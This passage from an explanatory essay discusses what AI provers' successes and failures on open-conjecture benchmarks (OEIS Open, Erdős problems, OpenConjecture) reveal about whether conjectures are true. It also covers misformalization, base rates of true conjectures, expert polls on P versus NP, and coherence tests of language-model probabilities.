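| GPT-5.6 Sol | random 100 | $200 | 43% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | random 100 | $200 | 29% |

With the $50 limit, a resolved conjecture cost between $6 and $10 on average, depending on the model. Giving the models 476,000 mathematics papers to consult made no difference, and neither did using a more elaborate agent.

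The share of conjectures resolved rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau. If that trend continued, raising the budget from $200 to $2,000 would resolve about 10 of the 56 conjectures that Claude Fable 5 failed on. So a failure at $200 is weak evidence that a conjecture can't be resolved, even by the same model.

On the smaller set, the resolutions split roughly evenly between proofs and disproofs. Of the 21 that cost $33 or more, 15 were proofs, including the five most expensive. This suggests that disproofs are often cheaper, although some took a great deal of computation. One example is the disproof of a 2013 conjecture by Sun about the sequence 2¹ − 1, 2² − 2, 2³ − 3 and so on. Sun conjectured that for each n, if q is the nth prime, the first 2(q − 1) terms give every possible remainder on division by n. This fails at n = 550,172,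 where one remainder is still missing after more than 17 million terms.

These counts do not determine a and b. Suppose a prover attempts 100 conjectures, proves 20 and disproves 20, leaving 60 open. If 50 of the 100 are true, a and b are both 0.4, and half of the open ones are true. If 75 are true, a is 0.27 and b is 0.8, and 55 of the 60 open ones (92%) are true. If only 30 are true, 10 of the 60 open ones (17%) are true. Interpreting a failure therefore requires knowing what share of such conjectures are true, which the benchmark can't supply.

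AlphaProof Nexus had attempted the same 492 conjectures a few months earlier. Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that it resolved 44 of them (9%), at a similar cost per success. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, so it must have settled at least 103 of the 448 that AlphaProof Nexus had failed to resolve. The chances a and b depend on the system as well as the kind of conjecture, and one prover's failure can lose most of its value as evidence when a better prover appears.

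The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaProof Nexus. It ran on an older model, and a person checked that the conjecture behind each of its 44 results had been translated correctly. Adamczewski used the Lean statements as they were, so some of the 147 results may not settle the corresponding conjectures in the encyclopedia.

### Harder problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, ranging from obscure to famous. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 available Lean statements of open Erdős problems, with a limit of 3,000 rounds of work on each. It resolved nine (2.5%). Some of these statements are parts or variants of problems. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine come from seven problems, four of which are unambiguously resolved.

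FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures that Bloom, who runs the website that catalogs Erdős problems, chose as the most interesting and difficult. Each would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person settled it. In September 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom reported results for five models, with one attempt at each conjecture and a limit of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

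When a prover succeeds so rarely, its failure to either prove or disprove a conjecture is almost no evidence about whether the conjecture is true. If the success rate is 3% and the credence beforehand is 0.6, such a failure can lower the credence only to 0.59, if all the successes are proofs, or raise it only to 0.62, if they are all disproofs.

Adamczewski and Bloom also let GPT-6 Astra try again, in some cases with more money, which brought the total to five conjectures:

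| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem #1 dates from 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers, none larger than N, in which different subsets always have different sums. The powers of two from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹ have this property. Erdős conjectured that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but GPT-6 Astra showed that for any fraction, however small, some such set has N below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The cheaper of its two disproofs cost $405, so under the $300 limit this false conjecture counted as a double failure.

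Every attempt succeeded on two of the five conjectures, but only one in three succeeded on two others. Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, 172 in all, and none succeeded. Attempts on the same conjecture are therefore far from independent. With p = 0.6, a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, three independent double failures would raise the credence to 0.72. If the prover always succeeds on some statements and always fails on others, the second and third failures add no evidence, and the credence stays at 0.64. The correct value is probably between these two, so multiplying the likelihood ratios from repeated runs of one model overstates the evidence.

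Later events also show that a prover's failure to resolve a statement may mean little. The provers resolved none of the 100 open statements in the fixed set, but Firsching and colleagues later reclassified 17 of them as solved. Thirteen now have a formal proof, and one follows from a result on a related conjecture. The other three had already been settled in the literature, but the people who formalized them didn't know it.

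### Refuting wrong answers and false lemmas

A failed refutation is more informative when the prover is good at refuting. The three problems that AlphaProof solved at the 2024 IMO asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as all the functions that satisfy a given equation. A version of Gemini produced 500 candidate answers for each problem, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1, 98% of those to problem 2 and 7% of those to problem 6.

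Here b is known because the right answers are known. Suppose exactly one of 500 different candidates is right, so each starts with a probability of 0.002. On problem 1, about 5 wrong answers survive along with the right one, so each survivor has a probability of about 1/6. On problem 2, the probability is about 1/11. On problem 6, about 464 wrong answers survive, so the probability barely changes. Surviving the same prover's ten-minute search was therefore strong evidence on problems 1 and 2 but almost no evidence on problem 6, the hardest of the competition. An estimate of b from the first two problems would have been badly wrong for problem 6.

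Refutation is also useful inside a longer proof. AlphaProof Nexus can send a subgoal to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. The system adds any disproof to the model's instructions, so the model can drop a plan that depends on a false lemma. Disproving a lemma rules out one route to a proof without refuting the main conjecture.

In *Formal Conjectures*, disproofs serve mainly to find errors in definitions. Its contributors state easy special cases and known results next to each open conjecture. If a prover disproves one of these, a definition is probably wrong. Reviewers run AlphaProof on new submissions for this reason, and most of the proofs and disproofs they inspect reveal mistakes in the formal statements. An unexpected disproof is often better evidence of an error in the formalization than of an error in the mathematics.

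Mathematicians can also use refutation to learn which conditions a theorem needs. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that worked on number theory conjectures its users had proposed. It proved them, showed that one assumption was unnecessary, and built a counterexample for the case where another condition was missing.

A problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green asks whether two collections of functions are the same. AlphaProof Nexus first settled a version for functions with real values, but Green explained that the intended question was about complex values. The system could not immediately prove that version, which hinted that the two collections differ. Numerical experiments then suggested a specific counterexample, and AlphaProof Nexus proved that it works.

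### When the formal statement differs from the conjecture

The answer to the first part of Erdős problem #741 depends on the definition of density. The question is whether a set A whose sums A + A have positive density can always be split into two parts whose sums also have positive density. Density is the share of whole numbers that a set contains in the long run, but when that share keeps fluctuating, one can use its upper or lower limit instead. AlphaProof Nexus disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version for lower density was still open when Adamczewski and Bloom wrote. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted an answer to #741 therefore could not tell whether it was yes or no.

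Firsching and colleagues sort misformalizations into three groups. In the first, the informal statement is clear but the Lean translation is wrong. In the second, the informal statement omits something mathematicians take for granted, such as the exclusion of trivial cases. In the third, the source itself is mistaken. They have corrected 291 misformalizations so far, at least 83% of which were translation errors.

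Erdős problem #978 belongs to the second group. It asked whether a polynomial of degree k takes infinitely many values not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. If the (k − 2)th power of some prime divides every value, the answer is trivially no. After several attempts to formalize the problem, its published wording changed to exclude this case and some others.

To see how common such errors are, Firsching and colleagues audited the test set of 100 statements that are not open problems. At least 14 did not match their sources. Seven had a slightly different meaning but were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. When an error makes a statement unprovable, failing to prove it is no evidence about the real conjecture, and proving a statement that an error has weakened is little evidence.

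On a hard benchmark, even a few weakened statements can account for most of a prover's verdicts. Suppose that 3 of 100 open statements are trivial by mistake, and that a prover settles all three and 2 of the other 97. Three of its five verdicts are then about the wrong question. *Formal Conjectures* therefore requires a person to inspect every claimed solution to an open problem.

A valid proof of a wrongly formalized conjecture can leave the credence in the original unchanged, as happened in OEIS Open. In 2016 Neil Sloane, the founder of the OEIS, conjectured that one of its sequences matches a sequence in a published figure, apart from a shift in the numbering. The Lean version defined the figure's sequence as a copy of the OEIS sequence, and a model proved the match by choosing a shift of zero. The proof cost about $3, and the benchmark counted the conjecture as resolved.

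Checkers can also disagree about flawed statements. Adamczewski retested Claude Opus 4.8's solutions with a second program, which rejected solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two solutions that the first program had rejected for lack of computing resources. Together, these changes reduced the number of resolved conjectures from 147 to 144.

### Statements that the axioms do not settle

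Some conjectures may be independent of Lean's axioms. A prover would then find neither a proof nor a disproof, however long it ran, and its failure would not mean that it was weak. Adamczewski and Bloom mention this possibility for the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks for the fewest colors needed to color the plane so that any two points at distance 1 have different colors. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, if the question has an unambiguous answer. Their benchmark includes a separate conjecture for each number. A proof of one would refute the other two, but if the question is independent, a prover may be unable to settle any of them.

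The update formula still holds if a is the average chance of finding a proof over all the ways the statement could be true, including those in which it has no proof, and b is the corresponding average for disproofs. But it helps to list independence separately. Suppose a conjecture has probability 0.59 of being provable from the axioms, 0.39 of being refutable and 0.02 of being neither. If the prover finds an existing proof with probability 0.4 and an existing disproof with probability 0.5, then after it fails to find either, the three cases have weights of 0.354, 0.195 and 0.02, and the probability of independence rises from 2% to 3.5%.

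With a much stronger prover, which finds an existing proof or disproof 90% of the time, the weights are 0.059, 0.039 and 0.02, and the probability of independence rises to 17%. Current provers are much weaker than this on famous problems, so their failures are hardly any evidence of independence. Even with a much better prover, no number of failures would establish independence, because a proof could always exist just beyond the budget. Mathematicians need a separate proof that the conjecture can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms.

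A benchmark that accepts only a proof or a disproof also counts some useful results as failures. For example, a model might show that a conjecture about an integer sequence implies the Collatz conjecture. The sequence conjecture would remain open, but mathematicians would learn that it is at least as hard to prove as Collatz and that they should be no more confident in it than in Collatz.

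## How often open conjectures turn out to be true

Updating on a model's verdict or a prover's failure requires a starting credence. Without special knowledge of the conjecture, a natural starting point is the base rate of truth among comparable conjectures. The base rate can matter more than the evidence. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview labeled 81% of true research statements and 39% of false ones as true. If 44% of comparable conjectures are true, one that Gemini labels true has a 62% chance of being true. If 80% are true, the chance is 89%, and even a conjecture that Gemini labels false is slightly more likely to be true than false.

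### Choosing the comparison class

Every conjecture belongs to many classes. Suppose a claim about graphs appeared in a preprint last month, and a computer has checked it for all graphs with up to ten vertices. One could compare it with other recent conjectures, with other conjectures in graph theory, or with others that passed a similar check. The share of true statements may differ between these classes, and no agreed rule determines which to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Conjectures in a narrower class are more similar to the one in question, but fewer of them have been settled.

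Known cases that resemble a conjecture can be weaker evidence for it than their number suggests, as an example from the mathematician Timothy Gowers shows. The Ramsey number R(k, k) is the smallest number of people among whom there must be either k who all know one another or k who are all strangers. It lies between 2^(k/2) and 4^k. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) writes that nearly all specialists seem confident that it grows roughly like C^k for some fixed C, rather than oscillating forever between two growth rates. Many natural quantities are known to grow this steadily, and Gowers can think of none that oscillate. But many of them grow steadily because they satisfy the same simple inequality, which Ramsey numbers may not satisfy. These examples are therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent cases.

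### Two hundred conjectures from recent papers

Jenne and colleagues sampled conjectures at random instead of choosing them by hand. By June 2026 their dataset, OpenConjecture, held 1,924 conjectures from new mathematics preprints, after language models had removed statements that looked settled or were only background. The team drew 200 papers and took one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures did not dominate the sample.

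Three OpenAI models attempted the conjectures in turn. Each later model worked only on what was still unresolved and could read the earlier attempts.

| Pass | Model | Attempted | Counterexamples | Proofs | Proofs as share of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 40% |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 42% |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 65% |
| Total | | 200 | 70 | 55 | 44% |

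A new instance of the same model reviewed each of the 125 results and passed about 105 (84%). No expert checked any of them, and the reviewing instance may make the same mistakes as the one that produced the answer. Jenne and colleagues warn against treating the figures as rates of newly solved problems. Nine of the proofs were for conjectures that a revision or a later preprint had already settled.

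Many of the counterexamples were simple. Of those from the first two passes that survived review, a model classified about 60% as standard examples that a specialist would try early, and the rest as routine constructions. The cycle on five vertices refuted one conjecture in combinatorics, and the trivial group, which has a single element, refuted one in number theory. Five of the six counterexamples from the third pass were less obvious.

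The reviewing models also classified a significant portion of the counterexamples from the first two passes as probably refuting only the wording. One relied on a missing geometric condition, much like the two flawed answers in the geometric analysis study. Some answers included a note that they refuted the conjecture exactly as stated, followed by changes to the wording that would avoid the counterexample.

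If all 125 results are correct, between 27.5% and 65% of the 200 conjectures are true, depending on how many of the 75 open ones are true. If half of the 70 counterexamples refuted only the wording, those 35 conjectures would still be open in their intended form, and the upper limit would rise to 82.5%. The sample therefore puts only loose limits on the base rate.

### The most discussed problems

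Counterexamples are much less common among results on famous problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with 56% of the results in OpenConjecture. They also made up only about a quarter of human results on the same problems over the past decade, so the low share seems to come from the problems rather than from AI being bad at finding counterexamples.

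OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 has a similar share of counterexamples. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 78 among results on 372 problems, or 21%. The release covered many famous problems and the two counts probably overlap, so this is not independent support.

A fifth being counterexamples does not mean that four fifths of the conjectures were true, because a general argument can disprove a conjecture without a specific counterexample. Some results are also partial. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and reported special cases for another 27%. Other problems have no conjectured answer, such as whether an algorithm can decide if any given equation has a solution in fractions.

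### What could explain the difference

One likely cause is earlier testing. Suppose half of all new conjectures are true, and that over the following decades mathematicians refute 80% of the false ones and prove 40% of the true ones. Of every 100 conjectures, 30 true ones and 10 false ones are then still open, so the share of true statements among open conjectures has risen from 50% to 75%. Many conjectures in recent preprints have not been tested in this way. Jenne and colleagues suggest that some had never been seriously attempted, and the median cost of the first pass was only about 97 cents per conjecture.

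Whether a conjecture turns out to be true also depends on how carefully it is stated. Mathematicians have usually corrected the wording of a famous problem long before anyone solves it. For example, some of Paul Erdős's problems were ambiguous, and Thomas Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). A conjecture in a preprint may depend on assumptions from the introduction or on assumptions that specialists take for granted. When Jenne and colleagues used a model to extract the necessary context for each conjecture, another model often classified the extract as insufficient.

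Some projects now record solutions to incorrectly stated problems separately. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers' AI agents work on open problems, has a category for them, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. The site reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November 2026. Anyone estimating a base rate should leave out solutions to incorrectly stated problems.

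Selecting conjectures by fame may also favor true ones directly. Papers often mention a conjecture because their theorems depend on it, and mathematicians are more willing to build on a conjecture they believe. If those beliefs are better than chance, the most frequently mentioned conjectures will be true more often than a random sample.

### How the order of settling biases the base rate

Even if every result is correct and every conjecture is well stated, the share of true statements among settled conjectures can differ greatly from the share among all conjectures. Suppose 1,000 of 1,400 hypothetical conjectures (71%) are true, and in each round of work mathematicians refute half of the false conjectures that are still open but prove only a tenth of the true ones. After the first round, 100 of the 300 settled conjectures (33%) are true.

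| After round | Proved | Disproved | True among settled | True among open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 33% | 82% |
| 2 | 190 | 300 | 39% | 89% |
| 3 | 271 | 350 | 44% | 94% |
| 20 | 878 | 400 | 69% | nearly 100% |

After the first round, using the settled conjectures as a base rate would give each open one a credence of 0.33, when the right figure is 0.82. The error comes entirely from the order in which the conjectures were settled. If proofs were easier to find than counterexamples, the estimate would be too high instead of too low.

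The OpenConjecture results fit this pattern, since the share of proofs rose from about 40% in the first two passes to 65% in the third. The third pass had only 17 results, so the rise could be due to chance, and the change of model may also have contributed. In OEIS Open, proofs and disproofs were about equally common overall, but the most expensive results were mostly proofs.

OpenAI's October results cannot be corrected for this bias. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and has not released data on which ones its system failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Suppose for simplicity that every problem was a conjecture, that the 78 counterexamples were the only disproofs, and that the other 294 results were full proofs. The share of true conjectures among the 4,000 could be anything from 7% to 98%.

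A new technique can lead to several proofs or disproofs in a short time. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and that human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture a week later. A base rate from a few busy months may therefore reflect the techniques that happened to appear then.

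### Why mathematicians believe unproved statements

Mathematicians usually have more evidence about a conjecture than a base rate. Gowers describes them as extremely confident of Goldbach's conjecture, almost certain that P ≠ NP and "quietly confident" of the Riemann hypothesis. He says they also think there is probably no fast way to factor large numbers, but would not be very surprised to be wrong. These judgments are informal and not numerical, but Gowers argues that research depends on them, because mathematicians must constantly decide which statements are worth trying to prove.

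Computers have verified Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10^18. The philosopher Alan Baker argued that this should add little confidence, since almost all numbers are larger and the small ones may not be typical. Gowers finds other evidence much stronger. A random model of the primes, like the one behind the estimate for twin primes, predicts that each large even number is a sum of two primes, and in roughly how many ways. Multiples of 3, for example, should have about twice as many ways as other even numbers. The match is rough for small numbers (96 is a sum of two primes in seven ways, and 98 in three), but the predictions are very accurate for larger ones. They could have failed in many more ways than the conjecture itself, so their success is stronger evidence.

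Gowers's second example is the belief that pi is normal, meaning that every string of digits occurs as often as it would in a random sequence. Nobody has even ruled out that the digits are all 0s and 1s from some point on. Gowers argues that any bias would need a reason, and that nearly all the reasons he can imagine would produce a bias visible within the first million digits. The 62.8 trillion digits known when he wrote show no sign of bias.

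Patterns in numbers can mislead. The number e^(π√163) is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, so someone who calculated only twelve decimal places would probably guess that it is a whole number. The same reason explains why it is so close to a whole number and why it isn't one. This pattern lasts for a long time and then stops, whereas if pi is not normal, a pattern must start only after trillions of digits, which Gowers finds much harder to imagine.

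Gowers generalizes this into a "no-miracle" principle that a surprising mathematical statement will be true only if there is a reason for it. He argues that when mathematicians call a conjecture probably true, they mainly mean that such a reason probably exists. Their credence is therefore closer than one might expect to a probability that the statement is provable.

The principle applies only to natural statements, which Gowers roughly defines as those that do not depend on arbitrary constants. A claim about a particular distant digit of pi, for example, can be true for no interesting reason. Naturalness is therefore another way to choose a comparison class, and it would separate Goldbach's conjecture from many OEIS conjectures about specific integer sequences.

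### Beliefs about conjectures that are now settled

Mathematicians' guesses about open conjectures have a mixed record. *Guess Which Way?* (2024), a post on a blog about complexity theory, gives the four color theorem as a case where the usual guess was right. The theorem states that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Most mathematicians also expect the Riemann hypothesis to be true, but it remains unproven.

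Several other conjectures turned out to be false. One was the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős proposed in 1946. It says that the maximum number of pairs exactly 1 apart among n points in the plane grows only slightly faster than n. The Algorithmic Bridge describes its disproof as overturning the consensus. In July 2026, AI systems also helped to refute the Maxwell conjecture after 153 years and the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture after about 30.

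The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, was disproved in the same month, as Fortune (2026) reported. It states that if a map given by polynomials has a Jacobian determinant that is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses it. Levent Alpöge found a counterexample after a weekend of work with AI. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney said that it showed mathematicians had been approaching the problem in the wrong way, according to *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. His comment suggests that many expected the conjecture to be true, but he made it after the counterexample was found, and it doesn't record how likely anyone thought the conjecture was beforehand.

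OpenAI's October release provided more examples. One summary in *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the result on Hadwiger's conjecture, which concerns graph coloring, overturned something mathematicians had thought fundamental. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses another result from the release, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Complexity theorists had long disagreed about that conjecture, so its proof is little evidence of how reliable their shared beliefs are.

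These refutations don't prove that mathematicians were overconfident. Even well-calibrated mathematicians who gave each of 60 conjectures a credence of 0.95 would expect about three to be false. Measuring calibration would require a fixed list of conjectures with numerical credences recorded in advance, and no such list seems to exist for these cases. Memorable examples are a poor substitute because refutations of widely believed conjectures attract more attention than proofs of them.

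### Polls on P versus NP

The computer scientist William Gasarch polled colleagues on P versus NP three times, producing the best record of expert opinion on a single open problem. The third poll's results appeared in 2019 in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*.

| Poll | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | P ≠ NP among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 87% |
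| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 88% |

*Guess Which Way?* treats the rise from 61% to 88% of all respondents as growing confidence, but the share hardly changed among those who chose a side. The rise came mainly from a drop in "don't know" answers, from 22 in 2002 to none in 2019. Gasarch suspects the format contributed, because the 2019 poll used an online form with fixed options, while earlier respondents could write whatever they liked.

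The share of respondents who vote for a statement can also differ from their average credence in it. Someone should vote for P ≠ NP if their credence in it is above 0.5, so if 88% of respondents vote that way, the average credence could be as low as 0.44 or as high as 0.94. Of the respondents Gasarch counted as experts, 99% chose P ≠ NP, which makes a high average more likely but does not establish one.

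Claimed solutions to an open problem can be a poor guide to what experts believe. Most experts believe P ≠ NP, but Gerhard Woeginger's list of 116 claimed solutions, last updated in September 2016, contained 62 for P = NP and 49 for P ≠ NP. Claims of equality may be more common partly because a single fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem would prove it, while a proof of inequality has to rule out every such algorithm.

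Gasarch also asked those who believed P ≠ NP what they would guess if three respected theorists told them the problem had been resolved, but not which way. Of 89 respondents, 72 would still guess P ≠ NP and 17 would switch to P = NP. Gasarch would switch too, because an algorithm showing P = NP could appear at any time, while a proof of P ≠ NP seemed very far away.

Switching can be consistent with a high credence. Let p be the credence in P ≠ NP, a the chance that someone would have proved it by now if it is true, and b the chance that someone would have proved P = NP by now if that is true. After the announcement, the credence in P ≠ NP becomes

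pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With p = 0.95, this falls below 0.5 if b is more than 19 times a. Someone can therefore be 95% sure that P ≠ NP and still guess P = NP on hearing that the problem has been resolved. Some respondents also considered who would announce the result. Lance Fortnow reasoned that complexity theorists would announce P ≠ NP, while experts on algorithms might announce a different result.

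### Agreement on truth, disagreement on timing

In the 2019 poll, about two thirds of respondents expected P versus NP to be resolved before 2100. Twenty-six chose the 2020s, and 11 answered that it would never happen. Fortnow compared people who believe P = NP to those who think Elvis is alive, but said he would always forecast a resolution 50 years away. He was treating a breakthrough as equally likely in every year, so the expected wait does not shrink as time passes.

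By late 2026, AI results had changed some forecasts but not others. According to *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026), Anthropic had just released a proof resolving a problem that theorists had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP. Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog post that week that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. In December, Fortnow still saw no good approach and did not expect a proof in his lifetime.

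Forecasters were recently off by about nine years on when the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved. A week before Alpöge released his proof, they still expected a resolution in 2035, according to a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

If Aaronson and Fortnow both gave P ≠ NP a probability of 0.99, a proof next year would raise that probability by only 0.01, but Fortnow would have to revise his view of how hard the problem was.

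## Whether learned estimates meet the theoretical standards

Nobody can score a probability for an open conjecture until someone settles it, but some errors can be found without knowing whether the conjecture is true. If a model gives a conjecture a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6, at least one of the numbers is wrong. Researchers have tested many models for this kind of incoherence, though almost always on subjects other than mathematics. The other standards are harder to test, and much of the evidence on them is indirect.

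### A bet against an incoherent pair

Suppose a model gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6, and a trader can buy or sell shares in each statement at those prices in dollars. Each share pays $1 if its statement is true. The trader sells one share of each and collects $1.10. Exactly one of the statements is true, so the trader owes $1 and keeps 10 cents. If the prices were 0.4 and 0.5, the trader would buy both shares for 90 cents, and together they would pay $1.

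In logical induction, a trader who owns shares in both a conjecture and its negation knows what the pair is worth without a proof, because exactly one of them is true in every plausible world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a market that pays only when someone proves a statement. Prices in such a market would estimate provability. The prices of a conjecture and its negation could reasonably add up to less than 1, since there might be no proof of either. The same is true of forecasts of a prover's success, since a prover can have a 0.3 chance of proving a conjecture and a 0.2 chance of disproving it. A test of coherence therefore has to use estimates of whether statements are true, rather than whether they will be proved.

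The 10-cent profit does not show how serious the error is, because a gap of 10 points matters more near 0 or 1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a bet that takes this into account. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to p′ gains ln(p′/p) if the claim is true and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it is false. If the claim starts at p and its negation at q, the most the trader can guarantee is

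profit = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

If a claim is priced at 0.5 and its negation at 0.6, the trader's profit is about 0.01, and the trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the prices are 0.01 and 0.89, their sum also differs from 1 by 0.1, but the profit is about 0.057. The claim's probability is then 1% if one trusts its own price, or 11% if one trusts the price of its negation.

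### How often models fail

Models from 2024 often failed such tests. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) wrote 517 claims on general subjects, each with a negation, a more specific version and a more general one. On a sample of these, GPT-4o's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to less than 0.9 or more than 1.1 in 59% of cases.

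Paleka and colleagues tested ten logical rules on questions about future events. They counted a failure when a trader could guarantee a profit of at least 0.01. The table shows five of the rules and how often o1-mini, an early reasoning model, broke them:

| Rule | Requirement | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
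| Paraphrase | Equivalent wordings get the same number | 56% | 53% |
| Implication | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 18% |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 24% | 23% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

The lower failure rates for implication and conjunction do not show that the model understood those relations better, because these rules only set limits, whereas the other three require exact equality, which small random variations can break. When Freedman and Toni tested implication, GPT-4o gave the more specific claim a lower probability in only 66% of cases, but they counted ties as failures, even though ties are coherent.

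Newer models do much better on the simplest rule, that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and found that their probabilities almost always followed this rule.

The method of obtaining a probability can matter as much as the model. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. When they used the probability the model assigned to the word "yes", the two probabilities, which should sum to 1, missed that total by 0.293 on average. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model rated "no" more likely for both questions. When they asked the model to write out its probabilities instead, the average error was 0.122.

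### Combining several judgments

Potash's main test was harder. It used the law of total probability, which for a statement X and another statement Z says that

P(X) = P(Z) × P(X given Z) + P(not Z) × P(X given not Z)

For example, X might be a news report and Z the claim that its source is careful, which the model had to judge from the source's record. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation, so the model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

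The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the combined answers by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Other models did worse when a claim had several linked parts and the evidence was in words instead of numbers. On those items, the average gap in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), was 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. A gap of 0.64 is roughly the difference between 50% and 65%.

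This test would be easy to use on conjectures. Suppose a model gives a lemma a probability of 0.5, and gives a conjecture a probability of 0.9 if the lemma is true and 0.3 if it is false. The conjecture should then have a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. If the model gives 0.75 when asked directly, its estimates are inconsistent, with a gap of about 0.69 in log-odds.

Averaging answers across different wordings of a question would reduce only some of these gaps. Potash asked a subset of the questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3's gaps mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging would reduce them. Gemini's gaps were just as large on average, but many kept the same direction in every wording, so averaging would help less.

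The 15 models in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) also had trouble with connected questions. Andrews and Sarkar asked for the probability that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges, then computed the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting at those probabilities. One set of answers gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighboring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. A trader who buys a third of a $1 bet on each range and sells a third of a $1 bet on the combined range earns about 1.1 cents whatever happens. The guaranteed profit rose when the questions linked two stocks or several days, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

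No study seems to have tested whether learned probabilities for mathematical statements meet the theoretical standards. The closest evidence is that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview must have labelled both a theorem and a contradictory version of it true in at least a fifth of cases. The model gave verdicts rather than probabilities, and the contradiction may have taken some work to see.

A mathematical test would have to use implications that are easy to see. For example, the twin prime conjecture implies that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 4, so a model should give the second statement at least as high a probability as the first. A test that included all valid implications would require logical omniscience, because any statement implies every theorem.

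### Coherence and accuracy

A coherent reasoner can still be badly wrong. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase tests.

Even so, coherent models tend to be more accurate. Across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the rankings by guaranteed profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. In the study by Paleka and colleagues, the correlation depended on which coherence rule was tested. For failures of the conditional rule, the correlation with the Brier score was 0.92 on prediction-market questions and 0.71 on news questions. For failures of the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so a model's score on the negation test alone is a poor guide to its accuracy.

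Potash found a similar link within each model, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62 between the gap for a question and the error in the direct answer. Part of this correlation is automatic, since two very different answers can't both be close to the truth. The gap also doesn't show which answer to trust. The combined answer was usually closer to the truth for Gemini, while the direct answer usually was for Haiku. But the gap can be calculated without knowing any outcomes, so a mathematician could use it to find a model's least reliable credences about open conjectures.

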